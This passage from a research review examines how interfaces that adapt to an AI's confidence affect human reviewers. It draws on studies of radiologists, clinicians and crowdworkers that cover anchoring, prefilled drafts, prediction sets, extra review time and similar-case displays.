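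That second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI, so most of its 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the triangle's effect. This AI was also least confident near a score of 0.6. The triangle marked a borderline finding as a "yes", and radiologists who saw it early tended to agree. A confidence-adaptive interface has a similar threshold, where two nearly identical cases can get very different screens.

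Anchoring mostly affected findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 76 percent of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65 percent in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical ones.

Seeing the AI's answer first raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. On the clearer findings, where the researchers expected experts to agree, the gain was two percentage points and the loss was four. If both differences are real, showing the AI's answer first raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94 percent of all findings. But the groups were small, and their accuracy figures when the AI was wrong had standard errors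 of two and four points, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

Answering first did not take longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. It did make the AI less influential, because radiologists rarely changed their answers afterward, revising only 5 percent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Asking people to decide first can therefore protect them from bad advice, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice.

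Fogliato and colleagues suggest two ways the workflow could depend on the AI's confidence, but they tested neither. Radiologists agreed with the AI's flags more often as its score rose, so it might be better for them to start with the findings the AI is least certain about. The second suggestion is to ask radiologists for written reasons when they contradict the AI on a critical finding whose score is far from the threshold.

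Their comparison isolates the timing of the AI's answer fairly well, although the second group also had to reopen a finished answer to follow the AI. It does not show what happens when the AI's answer is already filled in. There is a hint in how radiologists used a slider on the form to estimate the likelihood of each finding. The slider started at 0 percent, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed there. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell how many of these were considered judgements and how many were sliders left at the default without thought.

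### Following the AI or making the same mistake

People who accept a wrong answer may have been swayed by it, or they might have made the same mistake alone. The knee X-ray study in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* can distinguish these cases because its participants recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's.

Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers scored both the AI and the students against the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays, and they chose the images so that the AI was right on only 70 percent of them. The students' accuracy was 60.4 percent without the AI and 65.3 percent with it.

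A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels and judged 23 of the 50 to be borderline between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, students' accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, and the main statistical test did not detect a difference. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the borderline images, on which the AI had moved students toward the database's answer. Because the AI had learned from labels in the same database, the original scores partly reflected students' agreement with the database's conventions.

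Students made 1,377 decisions on the 27 clear images. Seeing the AI's answer led them to correct 61 wrong answers and abandon 40 right ones. Their final answer matched a wrong AI answer in about 107 decisions (7.8 percent). The paper calls all of these over-reliance, but students gave up a right answer in at most 40 of them. In at least 67, the student had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. A study that didn't record students' initial answers would have counted all 107 as evidence of the AI's influence.

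The panel's grades are also an imperfect standard, because its members often disagreed about the exact grade and graded the images as more severe on average than the database did. The students' results are a poor guide to how trained clinicians would behave.

After answering, every student saw the AI's confidence, but the researchers did not analyse its effect. The number displayed was |2p − 1|, or one minus the uncertainty score in Impetus, where p is the model's probability of disease. When the model was completely undecided, and so had about an even chance of being right, students saw "0%", which they could reasonably have taken to mean that the AI was almost certainly wrong.

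### Making it harder to disagree

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of effort, an online experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a value supposedly from an AI, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

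All participants could accept a suggested value with one click. Half could also reject it with one click, while the other half had to type in the right number to reject it. Everyone saw the same kind of suggestion, so any difference between the groups came from the extra work and not from anchoring. Participants who had to type in the right number rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through.

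The extra work also led them to reject fewer correct values, which roughly offset the useful corrections they missed. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent in the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong. In contrast, nearly all answers on a short path are right, so making them somewhat harder to change could raise overall accuracy, though it would let more of the confident errors through. Fogliato and colleagues propose requiring written reasons for overruling the AI on critical findings, which would make answers harder to change where a missed error is most harmful.

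A "Confirm" button, like the approval prompt of a coding agent, makes agreement almost effortless. Some tools also let people accept many suggestions with one click. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes this batch acceptance as the default in most commercial AI writing tools. It reports an experiment in which students received four sound and four flawed AI suggestions about their written proposals. One group of 62 students could accept all eight at once, but because of a configuration error, those who wanted only some of the suggestions could select no more than one. The researchers therefore used this group only as a rough baseline, and the experiment cannot show how much harm batch acceptance does.

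Beck and colleagues' participants had plenty of time and averaged 48 seconds on each of the seven tables, but how many errors they caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of numbers copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An attentive clinician may be fairly likely to catch a misplaced decimal point in a prefilled prescription, but a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient's kidneys is closer to the errors participants usually missed.

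The experiment also tested whether people trust a tool more after it has done well. The first three suggestions were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how they treated the next seven. Three cases may be too few to build or destroy trust, and a clinician who has confirmed hundreds of correct renewals could behave differently. General attitudes to AI were a better predictor, with more sceptical participants catching more errors and being more accurate. A bonus for the top tenth of performers did not improve performance.

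### When only the easy answers arrive prefilled

A blank field can also influence people in a confidence-adaptive interface. If the tool usually fills in what it recognises, they may assume a blank means there is nothing to enter.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that prefilled only some of its answers. Eighteen clinicians from nine US institutions marked medical terms in patients' notes and linked each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. This is hard because a term can be ambiguous. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. A note can also contain more than a hundred terms to mark.

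The tool prefilled labels for common terms that usually had one meaning, such as "hypertension", and the clinician could accept each with one click. For other terms, the clinician had to notice the term, highlight it, and choose from ten suggested labels or search for a better one. The aim was to save clinicians' attention for the difficult terms. The tool chose what to prefill based on how common and unambiguous a term was, which is related to the model's confidence but does not measure it. The researchers also varied how much help the tool gave and how accurate it was.

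The clinicians corrected wrong labels on the prefilled terms, but they were slightly more reluctant to intervene when the tool had marked the wrong stretch of text, and they added fewer terms of their own. In a survey afterwards, they said they had been thorough and mentioned no change in their behaviour. Each had spent about eight hours on the task, so the change was not just a first reaction to an unfamiliar tool.

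This result counts against the argument that prefilling easy answers frees people to concentrate on hard ones. The clinicians did less of the work that the prefilled answers were supposed to leave them time for. They may have assumed that unmarked terms did not matter, looked mainly where terms were already marked, or wanted to finish. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary what clinicians believed about why the tool left terms blank. The same uncertainty arises when screening software tags a mammogram as normal and the radiologist looks at it less closely.

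*Auto-Fill* (2026), a newer tool for filling gaps in data tables, enters a value only when its confidence passes a threshold, because wrong suggestions give users more to check and can corrupt later analyses. The main benchmark measures how many blanks a model can fill correctly while keeping at least 90 percent of its entries right. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model when every cell had to be filled, at 78.6 percent, but it lost this lead at the 90 percent standard because its confidence was less reliable. This fits Li and Steyvers's finding that the most accurate model is not always the best one to work with.

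The benchmark does not include users. At the 90 percent standard, one entry in ten can still be wrong, and the user has to find it among nine correct ones. If users assume that every filled cell has passed a strict test, they could find the remaining errors harder to catch, even though the threshold leaves fewer of them.

### Drafts of replies to patients

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians are supposed to check each draft before sending it. These tools generally offer a draft regardless of the model's confidence, so they can be used to study prefilling but not adaptation to confidence.

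*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, an observational study in a hospital outside the English-speaking world, found that clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58 percent of messages. Physicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 percent of its words. They wrote these replies faster than replies from scratch, but clinicians took longer to read before acting, and their total inbox time was about the same. They may have spent some of the extra reading time checking carefully, or they may just have had more text to read. Clinicians also chose which drafts to use, so the replies may have been faster partly because the messages were simpler.

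Other studies found similarly modest savings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, though reviewing and editing them could offset that gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

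That much editing suggests that clinicians do not just approve drafts without checking them. But someone can shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that it recommends the wrong drug. Fluent writing may make such errors easier to miss. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small comparison by Kaur and colleagues in which reviewers rated ten AI replies as more readable and more empathetic than ten replies by doctors, with no significant difference in accuracy. A clinician therefore learns little about a draft's accuracy from how well it reads.

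To measure how many wrong drafts reach patients, researchers have to know which drafts contain errors, and the surest way is to insert the errors themselves. They cannot get this number from adoption rates, editing rates or response times.

### Time saved without a measured loss

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for prefilling. One radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting half of their reports from a hospital-style template that describes a normal chest and the other half from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 generated the drafts from the original reports, with one to three errors deliberately added in half of the cases. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct.

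The median time per report fell by 24 percent, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the AI drafts. An independent radiologist found 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 signed reports written with AI drafts (0.27 per report) and 11 in the 29 written with the template (0.38 per report). The difference in errors was not statistically significant.

The sample was too small to rule out a serious loss. Only about fifteen of the reports began from a draft with planted errors, so a few more misses would have changed the result. The time saving was also uneven. One reader's average fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company, which one of them had co-founded.

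The drafts also took more than seven minutes to review, far longer than a ten-second confirmation, and readers had to examine the scan whichever text they started from. If the drafts saved time on typing rather than looking, readers may have checked as carefully as usual, which would explain why accuracy did not fall.

The comparison also differs from the usual one between a prefilled answer and an empty form, because the normal template is itself prefilled. It describes a healthy patient, so it is wrong for every patient who has an abnormality until the radiologist edits it. Acosta and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI draft is a worse starting point than this template, and they found no sign that it is. A confident tool that prefills "normal" would give radiologists the same starting point as the template, but they might now believe that a person or an AI had already looked at the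 scan.

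## Experiments on expanded review: more explanation, time and options

In the worked example, expanded review had to catch 89 percent of errors for the adaptive tool to match uniform review, which caught 80 percent. Whether it can depends on how designers use the extra minutes. Researchers have tried longer explanations, more time, lists of candidate answers and similar past cases, usually testing one at a time. Nearly all participants were crowdworkers or other non-specialists doing short tasks for small stakes. The only specialists in the experiments below were pathologists who searched for similar images.

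### Explaining the second-best answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations that changed with the model's confidence. When confidence was high, the screen highlighted the words that best supported the AI's answer. When confidence was low, it also highlighted the words that best supported the opposite answer, in a second colour. The idea came from a pilot study in which explaining both answers made people somewhat less likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while explaining only the top answer worked better when the AI was right.

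The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, with written arguments instead of highlights. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions, about as accurate as people working alone. In many earlier studies, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best by always following it.

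Every AI-assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, so the experiment tested whether an adaptive explanation adds anything to that number. The adaptive explanation made no significant difference on any of the three tasks, and it did no better than the fixed explanations. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence were 89 percent accurate, and people who also saw an explanation of the top answer were 88 percent accurate. One of the researchers then chose the highlights by hand, in case the AI's own were too poor to help. Accuracy still did not improve significantly, but on the beer reviews 70 percent of participants who saw these adaptive highlights called the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence.

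On all three tasks, every assisted group was more accurate than both the AI alone and people without help. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI and 82 percent for people without help. The gain was smallest on the book reviews, which had few cases that the AI got right and people found hard.

The adaptive explanations led participants to agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so a participant who became equally suspicious of all 25 would have abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. To benefit from the warning, participants had to work out which seven answers were wrong, and highlighting the opposing words may not have helped them do that.

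The AI made only one error on the 25 high-confidence reviews in each set, so the review tasks provide almost no evidence on the sceptics' worry about confident mistakes.

### Giving uncertain cases more time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, began with a mathematical model of anchoring. Their model describes a person choosing between two answers by combining the evidence in the case, the AI's answer and their own prior belief. Each can be written as odds in favour of one answer, and a rational person multiplies the three together. The model raises each to a power to represent bias:

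final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

When all three powers are 1, the person weighs everything correctly. Anchoring on the AI means that β is greater than 1. Suppose a student's records favour a fail by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass, and the teacher treats that prediction as 2 to 1 evidence for a pass. With even prior odds, the combined odds are 3 to 2 for a fail. If β is 2, the AI's prediction counts as 4 to 1, the combined odds become 4 to 3 for a pass, and the teacher follows the AI against the stronger evidence.

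Psychologists have proposed that people stay too close to an anchor because moving away from it takes effort, and they stop at the first plausible answer. If so, more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. The researchers told them the AI was 85 percent accurate, well above its true accuracy, and gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case in random order.

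In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48 percent of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10 percent of the time with either time limit. Extra time seems to have helped them reject bad advice without making them reject advice in general. The plausible effects ranged widely, though, starting close to zero.

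The next step was to allocate time according to the AI's confidence. For a fixed average time per case, the proposed policy gives the minimum time to cases where the AI is confident and divides the rest among the uncertain ones. For example, if the average is 17.5 seconds and half the cases fall on each side of the confidence threshold, a 10-second minimum leaves 25 seconds for each uncertain case.

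Rastogi and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal, assuming that more time never lowers accuracy on uncertain cases and never raises it on confident ones. The second assumption rules out cases where the AI is confident but wrong and a longer look would catch the mistake, so the proof can't settle the dispute between supporters and sceptics. The researchers still advise keeping some minimum time for confident cases in case the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated.

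They then tried the policy on 479 Mechanical Turk workers, with a confidence threshold of 0.75. Participants saw three facts about each student that the AI did not have, to imitate a professional with knowledge of their own. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high".

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low |
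|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when confidence is low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, same times plus a confidence label | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right on 60 percent of cases. Extra time without a label made almost no difference, even on the AI's low-confidence errors, which it was meant to help people catch. People given both extra time and the label caught significantly more of these errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the other AI-assisted groups.

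When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people with 25 seconds and no AI answered 61.8 percent of cases correctly (first row of the table). People who had the same time but saw the AI's answer with an explicit warning got 43.8 percent right (last row). The warning recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the wrong answer.

Changing the time without explaining why may also have made participants less likely to agree with the AI when it was confident. Those who had 10 seconds and no label agreed with it on 84 percent of high-confidence cases, compared with about 88 percent in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they had time to look closely only at its weakest predictions. The label reduced this effect. No group had the label without the change in time, so the experiment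 can't show whether people needed the extra seconds.

### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a list of possible answers. Like a confidence label, it shows people that an answer may be wrong, since a longer list means more doubt, but it also gives them alternatives. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any trained classifier and guarantees how often the list will contain the right answer.

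Suppose a hospital wants its lists to contain the right diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time. Its developers would take these steps:

1. Collect 99 past cases that the model did not see in training and whose diagnosis is known.
2. For each case, record a score of one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th from the bottom as the cut-off. Say it is 0.80.
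4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than 0.80, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient resembles the past ones, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the true diagnosis on the list. The cut-off's rank is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of past cases and α is the accepted failure rate. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

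The list grows with uncertainty because the model spreads its probability over more answers. If it gives one diagnosis 0.93, only that one passes the 0.20 bar. If it gives the top four 0.41, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.04, three pass. But if it gave seven diagnoses about 0.14 each, this simple version would produce an empty list for the patient whose diagnosis was most uncertain. The first two user studies below used a more elaborate method, RAPS, which adds labels from the most likely downward until their combined probability reaches a cut-off, with a penalty for very long lists.

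Developers can choose a stricter guarantee, but only by accepting longer lists. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a set containing diseases B and D at the 95 percent level as meaning a 95 percent probability that the patient has one of the two. Strictly, the 95 percent is an average over many patients. A model could meet that guarantee while including the right answer in 99 percent of its short lists and only 80 percent of its long ones. A confidence-adaptive interface would send the cases with long lists to expanded review, so clinicians reviewing them could be relying on a weaker guarantee than the one shown on screen.

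### Do longer lists help with harder cases?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues compared people who saw prediction sets, people who always saw the model's top three answers, and people who had no help. They set both kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often on test data, so a difference in accuracy between the first two groups could not come from one list being right more often.

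Each group had 50 people for each of three tasks, 450 in all, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Depending on the task, they named everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence as, for example, a politician or a sports team. They could always choose an answer that was not on the list, and they saw the correct answer after each trial.

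People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks. The effect sizes, which measure the difference between groups relative to the spread within them, were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, which are moderate by convention. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with prediction sets and 55.4 percent with fixed lists. Prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed.

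The result supports adapting to confidence but only weakly supports expanded review. Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which is when the model was most certain. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, depending on the task, while the fixed lists always had three. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from removing unnecessary options in easy cases. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets on the emotion task from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, fewer sets contained only one answer, and accuracy fell to 56.9 percent.

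People working with the AI were also less accurate than the AI alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2 percent of the time, eight points above people with the sets. Participants had not seen how the model ranked the answers, so they could not simply choose its top one. In Bansal and colleagues' study, teams of people and AI outperformed the AI alone on all three tasks, but participants saw the AI's top answer and the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to that of the participants.

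*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task, in which 600 Prolific participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI, a second saw the model's top answer, a third saw its top ten, and a fourth saw a prediction set. The second and third groups also saw the model's probabilities. Twelve of each participant's images were out of distribution, meaning they differed from the images the model had learned from, because the researchers had degraded them with heavy blur, frost or snow.

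On difficult images without such damage, people who used sets averaging 8 labels were 74 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for the top-ten group and 56 percent for the top-one group. When sets averaged more than 50 labels, the accuracy of people using them dropped to 53 percent. The images with longer sets were also harder, so the drop was not entirely due to the length of the sets.

On easy damaged images, people with prediction sets did worse than the others. Their accuracy was about 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for those who saw only the top answer. All three displays always contained the right label, but the extra options in the prediction sets made it harder to find.

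The case for expanded review is strongest where the model is likely to be wrong, and hard damaged images come closest to that.

| Display | Accuracy, sets averaging 30 labels | Display included the right label | Accuracy, sets averaging 91 labels | Display included the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | – | 52% | – |
| Top answer | 17% | 0% | 41% | 10% |
| Top ten answers | 36% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
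| Prediction set | 45% | 90% | 51% | 90% |

On the first group of images, people given prediction sets were nearly twice as accurate as people working alone. On the second group, the sets made no difference, while a short list that usually left out the right label did much more harm. People without AI were far more accurate on the second group, even though the model's sets for those images were three times longer. The model's uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to how much help people needed. Cresswell and colleagues had found the opposite on their undamaged material, where people without help did worse on the cases that received longer sets.

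The table is based on ten images in each group, which the researchers selected. The conformal guarantee does not cover damaged images, because they no longer resemble the cases used to set the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues found that sets for other damaged images still contained the right label about 80 percent of the time, but a different kind of change might lower that figure much further.

### Restricting people to the list

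Participants in both of those studies could reject the whole list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether that freedom helps. People using the strict version of their tool had to choose a label from the prediction set. Those using the lenient version were encouraged to do so but could choose any label. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, and those using the strict version were more accurate.

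*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why restricting people to the answers on a list might work. If they can choose freely, they have to learn when to choose an answer outside the list to perform well, and they may do so at the wrong times. The restriction removes that judgement, but it also makes an error certain whenever the right answer is missing from the list. Designers therefore have to choose carefully how often the list is guaranteed to include the right answer.

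Suppose, with invented numbers, that sets are guaranteed to include the right answer 95 percent of the time, and that people pick it 90 percent of the time when it is included. Their accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. Raising the guarantee to 99 percent means fewer sets omit the right answer, but the sets are longer and harder to choose from. If people then pick the right answer only 85 percent of the time when it is included, their accuracy falls to 84.2 percent.

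Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built an algorithm that finds the best setting by trying several on real users. It learns quickly because it assumes that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it. A single answer can then provide information about many settings. The lists it chose led to higher accuracy than those from an earlier method, which relied on a mathematical model of how people choose.

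The paper calls its participants "experts", but they labelled ordinary images, which requires no professional training. Restricting choices to the model's list could work quite differently for a doctor who knows something the model does not. If the patient has just mentioned a trip abroad, the list may omit the right diagnosis because the model doesn't know about the trip. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the question of how designers should build the sets when they expect experts to have knowledge of their own.

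There is little evidence from specialists on this question. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) presents such a tool for radiology and calls for randomised trials comparing radiologists' accuracy and speed with and without it. Until someone runs such trials, the case for restricting a specialist's choice rests on experiments in which people labelled pictures.

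### Showing similar past cases

A prediction set lists what the answer could be, while similar cases show how earlier examples turned out. In the prescription example, the clinician saw three earlier patients with similar blood results. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes the reasoning this encourages: if two cases have similar features, people expect them to have similar outcomes. One way to combine several cases is an average weighted by similarity:

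estimate = Σ(similarity × outcome) / Σ(similarity)

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as similar. Suppose a model compares patients mainly by age and blood pressure. It finds two patients for whom renewal was safe, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and one with failing kidneys for whom renewal was unsafe, with a similarity of 0.3. If a safe renewal counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, the estimate is 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85 in favour of renewal. If the model gave kidney function its proper weight, the similarities might be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and the estimate would fall to 0.40.

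A misleading neighbour can reinforce an error because many tools search for similar cases with the same internal representation that produced the prediction. If that representation doesn't account for the patient's kidneys, the search won't either, and it will return patients who were fine on the drug. To the clinician, these cases look like independent support from real people, but they result from the same oversight as the prediction. The risk is greatest for unusual cases, because the search returns the closest cases even if the database contains no true match.

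In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave pathologists a system that searched for tissue images similar to the one under examination and let them specify which kind of similarity mattered at that moment. The pathologists found more useful images with these controls than with an ordinary search, trusted the system more, and diagnosed no less accurately. They also used the controls in a way the designers had not planned, to test whether a strange result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. The controls did not depend on the model's confidence.

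*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of explanation, one that showed examples and one that marked the most important features. Participants made better decisions with examples, and with the AI's help they outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. The feature explanations increased over-reliance, as explanations of the top answer had done on two of Bansal and colleagues' three tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used their own intuition, since examples gave them more ways to notice that the AI might be unreliable.

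How a tool chooses its examples also matters. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared the nearest neighbours with neighbours selected for being typical of their class. When the AI was wrong, non-experts who saw the typical examples rated its answer's correctness at 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for those who saw the nearest ones. When the AI was right, the ratings were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35. The typical examples therefore made people more critical of errors without making them more suspicious in general, which neither adaptive explanations nor extra time had clearly achieved. The difference is modest, and the study compared two kinds of example, so it doesn't show how much examples help compared with having none.

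None of these three studies showed similar cases only when the model was uncertain. Doing so would save people from reading examples they don't need, but uncertain cases are also the ones for which good matches are hardest to find.

### Learning what a confidence signal means

All of these additions depend on users understanding what the model's confidence implies. A few of Bansal and colleagues' participants reported making up their own rules for this. One wrote, "If Marvin [the AI] was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." Most who reported a cut-off put it between 80 and 100 percent, but one put it at 65. Users can therefore apply their own threshold on top of the designer's, and the two may differ.

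*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied whether experience corrects such rules. Its 200 Prolific participants were given 50 trials each. In each trial, an AI named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. All the colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants saw the result immediately.

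| What the AI's confidence was like | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, and ended up as accurate as those with the standard one. Li and Steyvers explain this with a formula for the accuracy v that a person expects when the AI states a confidence of c:

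log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, people adjust both in proportion to how wrong their expectation was. The average b was 0.60 at the start, so people expected an AI reporting 50 percent confidence to be right about 65 percent of the time. To adapt to an overconfident AI, people mainly need to lower b, and to adapt to a reversed one, they need to make w negative. In the reversed group, 44 percent did not exceed 60 percent accuracy in the last 20 trials, and on average they ended up ignoring the AI's confidence. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15 percent failed to exceed 60 percent accuracy.

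This result is encouraging for tools whose confidence is off by a steady amount, provided users find out when the AI was wrong. Participants saw about 25 AI errors in roughly nine minutes. On a short path with a 2 percent error rate, a clinician would have to confirm about 1,250 cases to see that many errors, and would learn from them only if someone reported the outcome. The experiment also gave participants no other evidence to consider, which made it unusually easy to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

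When a tool adapts without displaying a number, users have the harder task of inferring the model's confidence from the screen they get. Rastogi and colleagues' participants could have taken a short time limit as a sign that the AI was confident, but without a label they agreed with it less.

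## Experiments on withholding the AI's answer and requiring a choice

In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a wrong answer with a warning did much worse than people who had the same amount of time but no AI. If warnings help so little, designers can make people think harder before they accept the AI's answer, or withhold the answer so that people have to choose for themselves. But people may resent the extra effort, and the withheld answer may have been right.

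### Making people think about every case

Cognitive forcing functions began in medicine and aviation, as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied them to AI advice. Their designs included having people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and showing it only on request. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people relied less on wrong suggestions with forcing functions than with ordinary explanations, but often found the most effective designs frustrating or complex. That dislike is another reason to use forcing functions only in uncertain cases.

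Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts for people reviewing longer AI output. Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of writing, such as an analysis of product reviews, that an AI had planned and then drafted. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, responded to a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One prompt asked what assumption lay behind a step in the plan. The other asked participants to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants got both prompts, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Each participant got the same treatment on every task, so the prompts did not adapt to the AI's confidence.

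People who got the assumption prompt missed the fewest errors, and people who got the "what if" prompt missed the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt works better than a plain button. Participants considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which prompt worked better. The groups reported similar mental workloads.

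A second analysis adjusted for the task and for differences between participants. In this analysis, the assumption prompt roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt. The order of all four groups was the reverse of that in the raw results, and people did better on the tasks with errors instead of worse. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case this analysis would favour the assumption prompt. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent, but they contradict each other, so the study is weak evidence for or against any particular prompt.

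### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Abstention forces a choice more directly because it leaves the person no answer to accept. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters how a tool announces that it is abstaining. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About 70 percent of these photographs contain no animal. An AI scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. If the score fell between two limits, the system deferred to a person. Otherwise, it accepted the AI's answer.

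The researchers chose the limits by trying many pairs and comparing the accuracy that the AI and people would achieve together. The chosen system deferred about 1 percent of photographs. The AI was right on 97.8 percent of the photographs it kept and 57.7 percent of those it deferred, so its score was good at identifying the hard ones. The researchers estimated that people would need at most three hours to review a month's photographs, instead of about 300. The savings are this large because nobody confirms the AI's confident answers, whereas on a short path someone would.

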